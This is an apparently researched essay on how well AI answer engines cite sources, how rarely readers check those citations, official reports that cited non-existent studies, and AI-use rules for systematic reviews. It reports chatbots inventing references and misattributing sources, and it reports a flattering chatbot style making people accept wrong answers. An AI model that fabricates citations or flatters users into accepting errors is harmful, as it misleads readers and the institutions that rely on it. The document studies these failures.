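| Qwen3 | 2.03 (lowest) | 3.22 (second of nine) |

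Mistral tended to cite relevant pages from weak sources, while Qwen tended to cite less relevant pages from stronger sources. Adding up the scores for each criterion hides this difference. Mistral's pattern is what one would expect from a system that chooses pages by relevance, as the older models in Wan and colleagues' experiment did.

The checklist also works poorly for invented references. Ouyang and Narechania gave a reference that didn't exist the lowest score for accuracy and relevance, but rated its currency, authority and purpose from the details the system supplied. An invented article with a recent date and a famous journal's name could therefore score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14, well above the average for Hunyuan's references. This might partly explain why Qwen scored low on accuracy (2.27) but high on authority. The researchers acknowledge that the checklist assumes its sources exist,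 and call for new methods.

A more basic limit of a fixed checklist is that the importance of each criterion depends on the question. A ten-year-old page should lose points for its age if the question is about this season's football results, but not if the question is about a nineteenth-century novel. Somebody has to decide how much each criterion matters for each question, and weighting all five equally fixes this in advance.

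### Journalists check the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest audit with human raters, concerns news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters rate 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and the journalists didn't know which product had written which answer. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. A problem was significant if it could materially mislead a reader or was similarly serious. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

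Gemini accounts for much of this. It had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the others, and excluding it would lower the overall figure from 45% to about 34%. The wording of the test may have contributed. Unlike most people's questions, each one began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded by writing "according to" the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published.

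The journalists' comments are the best evidence in these audits of what a check of citations alone would miss:

- Perplexity answered a question about why people hate Tesla partly from a satirical column, with no sign that it was a joke.
- Gemini answered a question about how long Vladimir Putin had been president from two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. It left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay.
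- ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech website that, according to Czech Radio, the army's secret service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation.
- Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on a Georgian broadcaster's site, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he hadn't made one.

In the first three cases, the cited page may well support the sentence next to it. The journalists objected because they knew something about the source that might not be clear from the page, such as its tone, owner or reputation. The fourth case is a mistake in reasoning that would be equally serious in a medical review, where a trial that doesn't mention side effects hasn't shown that there were none.

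Answers to factual questions were not always more reliable than answers to questions that call for judgement. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup and 47% for the number of people killed in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll kept changing as rescuers found more victims.

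The raters worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome. Public broadcasters compete with these products for readers, and the EBU used the results to argue for more control over how AI companies use its members' work. Project teams rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, which guards against exaggeration but wouldn't find problems the journalists had missed. The study rated only the products' answers. Journalists also make mistakes and leave out context, and without ratings of their articles on the same questions, nobody can tell how much worse the chatbots were.

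The products had also improved. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37%. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures, so there had probably been no new international round by then. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January.

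A smaller test found worse sourcing. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important news stories in Québec, with a link for each. Of the 839 links, 311 led to an actual article, and in 142 of those cases the chatbot's summary was fully accurate. Roy scored the results himself, with no human baseline, and the task was harder than most because it asked for that day's local news.

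*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes more recent audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement. If that pattern holds, measures such as citation accuracy will become less useful as the products improve, because comparing a sentence with its source won't reveal the remaining faults. Finding those faults requires people who know the subject, and their ratings can be out of date when published. OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT before the EBU published its journalists' ratings.

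## How readers check answers with citations

The auditors found bad citations by opening the cited pages. The case for citing sources depends on at least some readers doing the same. Click records, experiments with deliberately wrong answers, and a small observation of students all suggest that readers rarely open citations. It is harder to find out whether they check answers in other ways, and whether the answers they accept needed checking.

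### What people click on a results page

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center. The panel was recruited by postal address to make it as representative as possible, and its members installed software that recorded 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary with links.

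| What people did next | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, people searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't on the page.

The researchers counted a click on a citation if the next page a person visited matched one of the first three links in the overview. Google showed at most three links on a desktop screen unless the user asked for the rest, so the count excludes clicks on later links. A session ended when a person left the browser for at least five seconds, so switching to another program to write down the answer could end it. The researchers collected the results pages in April, and some overviews may have changed since people saw them in March.

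Even if the true click rate were two or three times as high, it would still be very low. But a low click rate doesn't show how often people failed to check an answer that needed checking. If 5 of every 100 overviews contained something worth checking, a click rate of 1% could mean that people checked a fifth of those or none. The records don't show whether an overview was right, what the person already knew, or what they meant to do with the answer. People may also click for reasons other than checking, and someone who doubts an overview may search again instead.

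Comparing pages with and without an overview is also difficult because Google shows overviews more often for long queries and questions. Someone who asks a question may want one fact and stop once they have it. The gap in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for these features, but it was smaller for longer queries. If they entered length as a word count, their model implies that an overview was associated with 47% lower odds of clicking a result for a two-word query and 21% lower odds for a ten-word question. They do not claim that overviews caused the difference.

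### Hiding the overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the cause directly in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States, though they had planned for about 1,500 in their pre-registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. Participants installed a Chrome extension and used Google as normal for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, removed the overviews and closed the gap they left for another, and sent a third to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

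Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 unpaid results when they saw the overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so the overview reduced clicks by 38%. When Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the overview caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised the reduction to 39.8% and reported that overviews increased searches with no click at all by 34.5%. PPC Land, a trade news site, dates the revision to June 2026.

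Overviews therefore replace visits to websites. Most of the lost visits were probably not made to check an answer, because without an overview people have to open a page to get an answer at all. But people who open a page for the answer also see who published it, how old it is and whether it is a satirical column. With an overview, they have to look this up separately. So people may judge sources less, even if they never deliberately checked anything before.

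Hiding the overviews did not change how easy people said it was to find information or how good they thought the results were. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic without a measurable benefit to users. But they did not test whether hiding the overviews affected whether people ended up with the right answers.

A publisher with its own search engine could more easily investigate whether readers open cited articles more often when an AI answer is wrong. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment on 37,561 readers of The Washington Post in autumn 2024. Above the search results, 10,922 of them saw an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's own articles, while the rest saw only the results. With records from an experiment like this, a publisher could later identify the wrong answers and compare how often readers opened the articles cited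 in those and in the correct ones.

### An experiment with wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) controlled which answers were wrong. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an old model. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, all with working links. For one question, the chatbot named either Colombia (right) or Venezuela (wrong) as the South American country with the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

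Half of the participants had a neutral chatbot. The other half had a warm one, which gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical models imply roughly these rates for a typical participant:

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 75% | 85% |
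| Agreed with a wrong answer | 35% | 53% |

These rates are uncertain. With the neutral chatbot, the 95% intervals run from about 42% to 93% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. But people clearly accepted many wrong answers that they could have checked in a few clicks.

The warm style doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (95% interval 1.1 to 3.9 times). The estimate for right answers was almost the same, at 1.9 times. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the effect for right answers narrowly missed significance. The simplest reading is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. The evidence for any effect is modest, since the effect was also not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together. Warmth did not clearly reduce accuracy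 either, perhaps because some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong option.

The experiment may understate overreliance. To remove careless participants, the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This rule is sensible for a paid survey, but people who quickly accept everything a chatbot says are also the most likely to be misled by it. On the other hand, many people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

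### Who checked

Participants tended to check everything or nothing. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some. About 59% never opened another AI source, such as a different chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine. 28% opened no page of any kind, and 13% neither opened a page nor sent the chatbot a message.

Hardly anyone used the chatbot's own citations, which accounted for only 1% of visits to ordinary websites, or about 20 visits for 1,194 answers. People who wanted to check an answer searched for it themselves. The search button beside the chatbot probably encouraged this, but the result is still an important reason to interpret the Google data cautiously, since a reader who never opens a citation may be checking the answer another way.

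Participants were no more likely to visit a website when the answer was wrong than when it was right. They were somewhat more likely to visit one if they thought the question was difficult for a chatbot. Differences between individuals accounted for about 90% of the variation that the other factors in the researchers' model left unexplained.

People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to visit ordinary websites. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to existing trust, but they measured trust after the questions. Someone who checked all six answers and found three mistakes might well have trusted chatbots less as a result.

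### Did checking help?

Participants who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, while visits to ordinary websites made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to searching the web.

Their further analysis gives a reason for caution. They separated the number of AI sources a person used on average from the number that person used on a particular question. People who used more on average were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more. If the extra sources had supplied the right answers, accuracy should have risen on those questions. People who like to consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task. The sources may also have helped, but if people used more of them on questions they found hard, that would hide the benefit.

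The design of the questions may explain why web searches didn't help. For each wrong answer, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results. At the time, a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela above Colombia for plant biodiversity, so a participant who looked it up could easily find support for the wrong answer. The questions are a severe test of web searching, but a realistic one, because chatbots often make mistakes when their sources conflict.

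Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news. People who searched online to evaluate a false or misleading article became 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. How much a check helps depends on whether the reader finds independent evidence, and searching for the wording of a false claim may lead to other pages that repeat it.

Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with medical questions, in which people with an AI tool could also consult other sources. Searching the web made them more accurate and less likely to agree blindly with the tool, but they still did worse than a group without AI. Yazan and colleagues' own experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether its participants would have done better without one.

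### Misplaced trust or saved effort

Researchers often interpret low rates of checking as a sign that people trust AI too much. Ouyang and Narechania drew this conclusion from a small study of 12 undergraduates, who used nine chatbots and answer engines whose references the researchers had scored. The students had to read each answer and judge its accuracy, but received no instructions about references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking them (about 12%). Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poorer references, which Ouyang and Narechania call a potential "trust gap".

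The students were supposed to judge accuracy, so checking was part of their task. But nothing depended on their judgement, and they may have known enough to assess some answers, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The 12% click rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that students opened a reference for about one answer in eight, which sounds low, or that they opened 12% of all references, which is about one per answer because ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5. With 12 students, the study is at most a reason to do a larger one, and the researchers call it preliminary.

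The other explanation is that people are sensibly saving effort, because a check is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. Yazan and colleagues paid their participants £12.50 an hour, plus a bonus of 10p for each accurate answer, which is equal to 29 seconds' pay. Since half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, even a check that always found the right answer would have earned only 5p on average, or 14 seconds' pay. Few people could find out in 14 seconds which country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. If participants had cared only about the money, hardly anyone would have checked, yet 72% opened at least one page.

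The all-or-nothing pattern also fits this explanation. The bonus was the same for every question, and the researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to look similar, so participants had little reason to check one answer and not another. A person who found one check worthwhile would probably have made all six. Participants couldn't tell which answers were wrong until they had checked, so their failure to check wrong answers more often than right ones isn't evidence of carelessness.

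Other comparisons suggest that people can save effort with little loss in performance on average. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did 24 tasks with both Bing's chatbot and its ordinary search engine. They performed equally well with both, and the chatbot took less effort. But they felt more successful with the chatbot, although they weren't, which is closer to misplaced trust.

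Selective checking works only if readers can recognise the answers that most need it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people are poor at this. The researchers showed each of 5,151 US AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong versions advised watering a snake plant every day, gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, and recommended a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of the wrong answers at 3.63 and that of the right ones at 3.78. They had no reason to work out the physics, but a reader who checks only answers that look suspicious would probably miss most of these mistakes.

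People take some account of what is at stake. Participants trusted medical answers less than those on the other two topics. In a separate survey of 1,000 users by the same researchers, 39% gave the importance of the subject as one reason for double-checking. Nearly 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, most often by looking for more information online. That figure may be so much higher than the 1% click rate on Google's citations because people check elsewhere, as they did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, but survey respondents may also exaggerate how careful they are.

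People probably skip checks more to save effort than because of misplaced trust, but misplaced trust explains more about what happens when they don't check. A reader can have good reasons to skip most checks and still be far too confident in the answers she hasn't checked. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the bonus and the error rate that participants are told the chatbot has. People who were sensibly saving effort would check more when either the bonus or the error rate rose. People who trusted the chatbot too much would keep accepting its answers even when a mistake was likely and expensive.

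### Readers who reject right answers

Readers also reject right answers. The typical participant with a neutral chatbot rejected about a quarter of them. People who thought a question was harder for the chatbot were less likely to accept its answer, almost regardless of whether it was right. For each standard deviation increase in perceived difficulty, the odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by 85%, and the odds of accepting a right one fell by 79%. Participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some of them may have called a question hard because they had found conflicting sources.

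Yazan and colleagues give the example of a participant who said that chatbots were "mostly wrong". They treat this as underreliance, but it was a reasonable attitude towards a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The same attitude would do more harm with a better tool. Suppose a reader rejects 25% of right answers and accepts 35% of wrong ones:

| Error rate of the tool | Right answers rejected, per 100 | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 |
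|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 5% | 23.8 | 1.8 |

With the better tool, readers reject right answers far more often than they accept wrong ones, so an interface that only makes them more suspicious could leave them worse off. Accepting a wrong answer may still matter more if it causes more harm, for example when the question is about a drug dose.

### When nobody opens the citation

A citation could make an answer look more credible even if nobody opens it. Warren and colleagues' screenshots are a good test of this because some included icons for sources that nobody could open. People trusted these answers slightly more (about 0.16 standard deviations) than answers with a confidence percentage, but the icons made no significant difference compared with showing no indicator. Each person saw only one answer and didn't have to act on it, so the experiment could have missed an effect that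 builds up with repeated use.

Links that people can open seem to have a larger and more useful effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations of the answer increased reliance on both, although inconsistencies in an explanation could help people notice that the answer was wrong.

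According to Warren and colleagues' summary of that study, sources also made participants more confident and seemed to make the chatbot's answers more credible. Participants who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, but some still accepted wrong answers. Those who checked may have been more careful to begin with, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

Some readers take the mere presence of a link as a sign of quality. One of eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research". The same person had followed links from chatbots to websites that didn't exist.

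### Changes to the interface

| Change | Effect on visits to sources | Effect on reliance or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding Google's overview (Agarwal and Sen) | Clicks on results rose from 0.38 to 0.61 per search | Reliance not tested |
| A neutral style in place of a warm one (Yazan and colleagues) | No clear effect | Odds of accepting a wrong answer halved |
| Adding clickable sources (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | No comparison possible without links | More reliance on right answers, less on wrong ones |
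| Showing source icons or confidence ratings (Warren and colleagues) | Not tested | Significant differences in initial trust of only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations |

Hiding the overview had the clearest effect on what people opened, but it also removes the product, and nobody has shown that it leads to better answers. A neutral style is easy to introduce and requires no extra work from the reader. But if a warm style makes people more likely to agree with right answers as well as wrong ones, a neutral style will make them reject more right answers.

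A more basic problem with confidence ratings is that they can also make wrong answers seem more accurate. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers with high confidence ratings to be slightly more accurate than answers with low ones (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5), and the effect was about the same whether the answers were right or wrong. Such ratings can therefore help only if the chatbot is usually more confident when it is right. When people learned that a confidently rated answer was wrong, they lost more trust in the chatbot, and the ratings then no longer affected their trust in it.

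Interviewees also disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to, even though the rating was supposed to encourage checking. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which has its own chatbot, so they had nothing obvious to gain from finding that such ratings do little.

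Marking the doubtful parts of an answer gives readers more precise guidance than one rating for the whole. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In another experiment they cite, people judging factual claims engaged more with the evidence when it was available in a drop-down panel beside the answer. Their own interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt from a source without leaving the page.

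Showing the excerpt seems the most promising of these changes because readers could find an unsupported sentence in seconds without having to be more suspicious. But it would help them less in judging the source than opening the page would, because a short excerpt may not show that the page is satire, that the manufacturer paid for the trial, or that a later passage contradicts the excerpt.

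## How institutions check synthesised evidence

Several recent government reports received official approval despite citing studies that do not exist, and outsiders found most of the mistakes. Readers who skip the citations in such reports are usually trusting that somebody checked them before publication.

### What approval missed

The best-documented case is the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, which the White House released in May 2025. According to AllSides' *Trump administration 'MAHA' health report cited nonexistent studies* (2025), the 14-member commission that produced it included the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the head of the Food and Drug Administration. Their agencies employ many people who could have checked the report.

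Two NOTUS reporters found that seven of the more than 500 sources cited in the MAHA report did not appear to exist (*The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*). They looked in journals' tables of contents, searched for titles online and contacted the listed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them that she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to her. A search for the title of another paper found only the MAHA report.

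By asking researchers about their own work, the reporters also found problems with how the report used real studies:

- It cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy works at least as well as medication, but the review had not looked at therapy.
- It cited a study of college students for a claim about children's sleep.
- It made a national claim about asthma prescriptions. The doctor named as the author of the invented source said that his real research couldn't support the claim either, because it covered one insurance programme in Texas from 2011 to 2015.

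The last two are examples of what GRADE calls indirectness. Looking up the references would not reveal these problems, because the studies are real.

The White House replaced all seven false references within hours. NOTUS reported that two replacements were real studies by the same authors and five were completely different references. It also reported that it was unclear whether they all supported the report's claims. *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025) adds that the corrections introduced new errors. The White House marked its changes at first, then stopped and removed the earlier notes. One researcher told NOTUS that a corrected passage still misstated his conclusion.

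Finding a new reference for an existing claim reverses the order of a systematic review, in which reviewers collect evidence before reaching a conclusion. Software may have encouraged this, but people can do it without software. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT, in dozens of the footnotes. This is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT invented all seven studies.

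In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte made similar mistakes in a report that City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes as an "independent assurance review" of a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The government paid A$440,000 for it, according to Newsday (2025). The report cited non-existent papers and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named. Both Deloitte and the department that published it in July 2025 could have noticed these errors.

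Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that a Deloitte report cited a book that didn't exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report attributed the book to a law professor at his own university, but it was far outside her field and he had never heard of it. Anyone could have confirmed that the book didn't exist, but Rudge knew to be suspicious because he knew the professor's work.

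In its revised report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model and, according to NDTV, removed more than a dozen fictitious references and footnotes. It also repaid the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte said the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations, and the US health department said much the same about the MAHA report. Rudge disagreed with Deloitte, arguing in PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* that nobody could trust recommendations with such a flawed foundation.

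Deloitte could be right that its recommendations still hold, because a report can reach a sound conclusion even when it cites false references. A reviewer could check by deleting every statement that relied on a false reference and seeing whether the recommendations still followed. That would be much stronger evidence than an assurance from the firm that made the mistakes.

ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*, iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* and Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, describe three more cases:

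| Document | What passed | Who exposed it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft national AI policy (April 2026) | At least 6 of 67 academic references did not exist | Reporters at News24, with confirmation from journal editors | The minister withdrew the draft |
| A 2025 threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong | Researchers at a German university | ENISA corrected some of the links |
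| A report on AI agents by the consulting firm KPMG | Untrue claims about how organisations used AI | UBS, the NHS and others named in the report | KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 |

South Africa's minister promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance", so someone was evidently responsible for checking the policy. A check of 20 randomly chosen references would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the policy's six fakes. The same check would have had a 67% chance of finding a wrong footnote in ENISA's report, but only a 25% chance of finding one of the seven false references among 500 in the MAHA report. When only a few references are false, someone has to check nearly all of them.

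### Why these cases are a biased sample

Outsiders can easily prove that a study doesn't exist, so most of the cases that reach the news involve invented studies. To expose the misuse of a real study, an outsider has to read it and know what it can support, and the institution can reply that experts disagree. Suppose 100 official reports cite invented studies and another 100 seriously misuse real ones. If outsiders expose 30 of the first group and 3 of the second, invented studies will look ten times as common as misused ones.

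News coverage also leaves out mistakes that officials caught before publication, so these cases can't show how often official checks fail. They don't show that AI has made official reports worse overall either, since people misread studies before language models existed. To measure this, researchers would need to audit random samples of reports from before and after the tools became common, including how the reports use real sources.

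ABP Live cites a study in Nature that found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in more than 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025, up from 0.3% in 2024. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes in real references, and some of the papers may not have been peer reviewed. Still, carelessness alone does not easily explain an eightfold rise in one year, and the rise suggests that many editors and reviewers do not look up references.

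Courts sometimes examine official evidence too, but usually after a policy is in place. If Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, is right, a US federal judge found that the health department had based a teenage pregnancy policy on citations that don't exist.

### Rules for review authors

Organisations that publish systematic reviews have written more detailed rules for AI. In November 2025, Cochrane issued a joint position with the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews on social policy, the health-care organisation JBI, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In this statement, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) allow authors to use AI on four conditions:

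- The authors remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI.
- They can show that AI will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.
- They report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.
- People oversee its use.

Authors have to name any AI tool they use, its version and the date they used it, and explain what they used it for and why they consider it sound. They must also declare any interest they have in the tool and describe its limitations. They generally don't need to report using AI to correct spelling or grammar.

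The statement uses "judgements" broadly. Its examples include deciding whether a study is eligible, rating risk of bias and grading certainty, but also extracting numbers, which is largely verification in Frederickson's sense. This suits disclosure, because readers need to know about both judgement and verification, but it doesn't help a team decide which outputs need a second reader and which need a decision rule.

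The conditions come from the Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. Thomas and Hair trace the history of RAISE in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, from a survey with 164 responses to a first version in September 2024 and three papers in summer 2025. By spring 2026, the team had updated these papers twice and submitted them to a journal. The third paper sorts uses of AI into five levels, from "acceptable" to "not acceptable".

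The software company Nested Knowledge has summarised the April 2026 version in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. The company sells review software, so it has an interest in how teams read the rules, and it warns that the summary is only its own interpretation:

| Stage of the review | RAISE position on language models, as Nested Knowledge reads it |
|---|---|
| Searching | For exploring a topic, or as an addition to an ordinary search |
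| Screening | Authors should validate the tool within their own review |
| Extracting data | Authors should validate the tool, and people should review its output |
| Rating risk of bias | As an addition to human ratings, and validated within the review |
| Combining numerical results across studies | Not acceptable |
| Writing text | For simple elements of a single study, but not for interpreting results across studies |

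By this reading, a research tool that takes a question and produces a finished answer breaks the rules at its last step, however well it screens studies. The reason given is that synthesising texts, unlike summarising them, requires deciding whether the studies can validly be combined and testing how robust the result is. This is the clearest case in which the rules reserve a judgement for people. The joint position is less strict, since it lists synthesising data from several studies among the uses of AI that authors should declare.

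### Validation and verification in RAISE

RAISE also distinguishes verification from validation, which sounds like Frederickson's distinction but is different. Thomas and Hair explain that, for some uses, people must verify the model's output by checking whether it is correct. For other uses, authors must validate the tool by testing how well it performs in their own review. If it performs well enough, Nested Knowledge says, authors may use outputs that nobody has fully checked.

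The difference is in how many outputs people check, not in whether a correct answer exists. Thomas and Hair list drafting the review question under human verification. But a person reading a model's draft question has no correct answer to check it against, and still has to decide whether the review should be about blood pressure or strokes.

Thomas and Hair put risk-of-bias ratings under validation, which needs a reference standard, normally the team's own ratings. According to Nested Knowledge's summary, such standards are hard to assemble because human reviewers often disagree. A team can still run the test, but it is likely to be much less conclusive than the same test of data extraction.

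### What counts as human oversight

"Human oversight" could mean that a person reads every output, samples some of them, or only approves the tool at the start. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, advises authors that they satisfy the oversight condition if they meet the other three conditions. She describes oversight as mainly a conscious, justified decision to use AI.

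Before that decision, Flemyng expects authors to examine what the tool is for, where its training and test data came from, how well it performs, whether the team can use it competently, and its terms of use. Reasons to reject a tool include that only its developer has validated it and that its output can't be audited. RAISE currently requires extra precautions for every tool based on a language model: authors must verify the outputs or validate the tool in their review.

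These checks don't require a person to look at every decision. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz give the example of an urgent review of public health measures for a national government. A tool that performs well enough could make the decisions on titles and abstracts itself, provided that it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. But a team under time pressure may not do the audits that could catch errors.

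This flexible approach is easier to defend than a rule that people must check everything. A tired person who approves 900 exclusions in a row may catch few mistakes, and a good test of the tool could protect the review better. However, it also means that readers learn almost nothing about what people did from the phrase "with human oversight". Cochrane's reporting template is more useful because Cochrane asks authors to describe the steps they took to review, verify or override the outputs.

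Health agencies use similar language. In 2024, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, urged caution and called for transparency, rigour and human supervision when using AI to prepare evidence. Canada's Drug Agency drew on NICE's position and advises using AI only where it is appropriate and valuable. Disclosure matters even more to these agencies because they receive evidence from drug companies with a lot of money at stake. A company could try several models or prompts and submit the result that most favours its drug. Agencies could guard against this by asking for a protocol fixed in advance and a record of every run.

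In the United States, a committee is updating the review standards that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2011. The National Academies' project page, *Finding What Works in Health Care*, lists the "appropriate use and human oversight of AI" as part of the committee's task. The committee must also consider how standards, particularly those based on consensus, affect resources, timeliness and rigour. This could matter more than any new rule for AI, since a requirement for human labour that rests only on consensus may turn out to achieve little.

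The project was still under way in spring 2026, and the National Academies held a public session on AI on 1 May. Thomas and Hair have asked the committee to adopt the four conditions in the joint position.

### Do the rules reduce errors?

No study has yet shown that institutions' checks catch the mistakes AI models make when synthesising evidence. Clark and colleagues concluded from tests of older models that the evidence did not support using generative AI without human involvement. But evidence that a model makes mistakes doesn't show that a given kind of oversight catches them.

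*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, August 2026) sets out the plan for CESAR, Cochrane's own test of AI tools. The study will compare tools with the usual work of two people across about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. According to slides for the National Academies, it will include both partly and fully automated methods, so it could show which tasks still need a person. Cochrane received 48 proposals and shortlisted two tools, with five in reserve. It aimed to finish in the second half of 2026.

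The researchers can add tools during the study and drop those that perform badly. Flemyng lists the limits they will use:

| Measure | Drop the tool if its result is worse than | Also drop it if even the optimistic end of the 95% interval is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | 92% | 97% |
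| Major errors in data extraction | 3% | 2% |

The last column makes the outcome depend on the amount of data. A tool that finds 18 of 20 eligible studies has a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% interval that reaches about 97%, so it is kept. A tool that finds 180 of 200 has the same sensitivity but is dropped, because its interval reaches only about 93%. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop testing a tool, but passing an early check with little data would be weak evidence that the tool is good enough.

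The limits for data extraction may also be stricter than people can meet. In the earlier trial of AI-assisted extraction, which Gartlehner also led, people working without a model missed 6.5% of the data and made serious errors in 2.7% of items. If CESAR counts errors in the same way, these results would pass the limits in the second column. But with 9,341 items, the interval for sensitivity would reach only about 94%, short of the 97% target, so CESAR would drop the people. Even if that interval is too narrow, the comparison shows that the target is demanding.

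CESAR's limits came from the RAISE recommendations, expert advice and a survey of what people expect from AI. In an earlier article on responsible AI, Cochrane observes that people often assume human reviewers are completely accurate, which is rarely true. Comparing the tools with people in the same reviews will guard against this assumption better than a fixed limit can.

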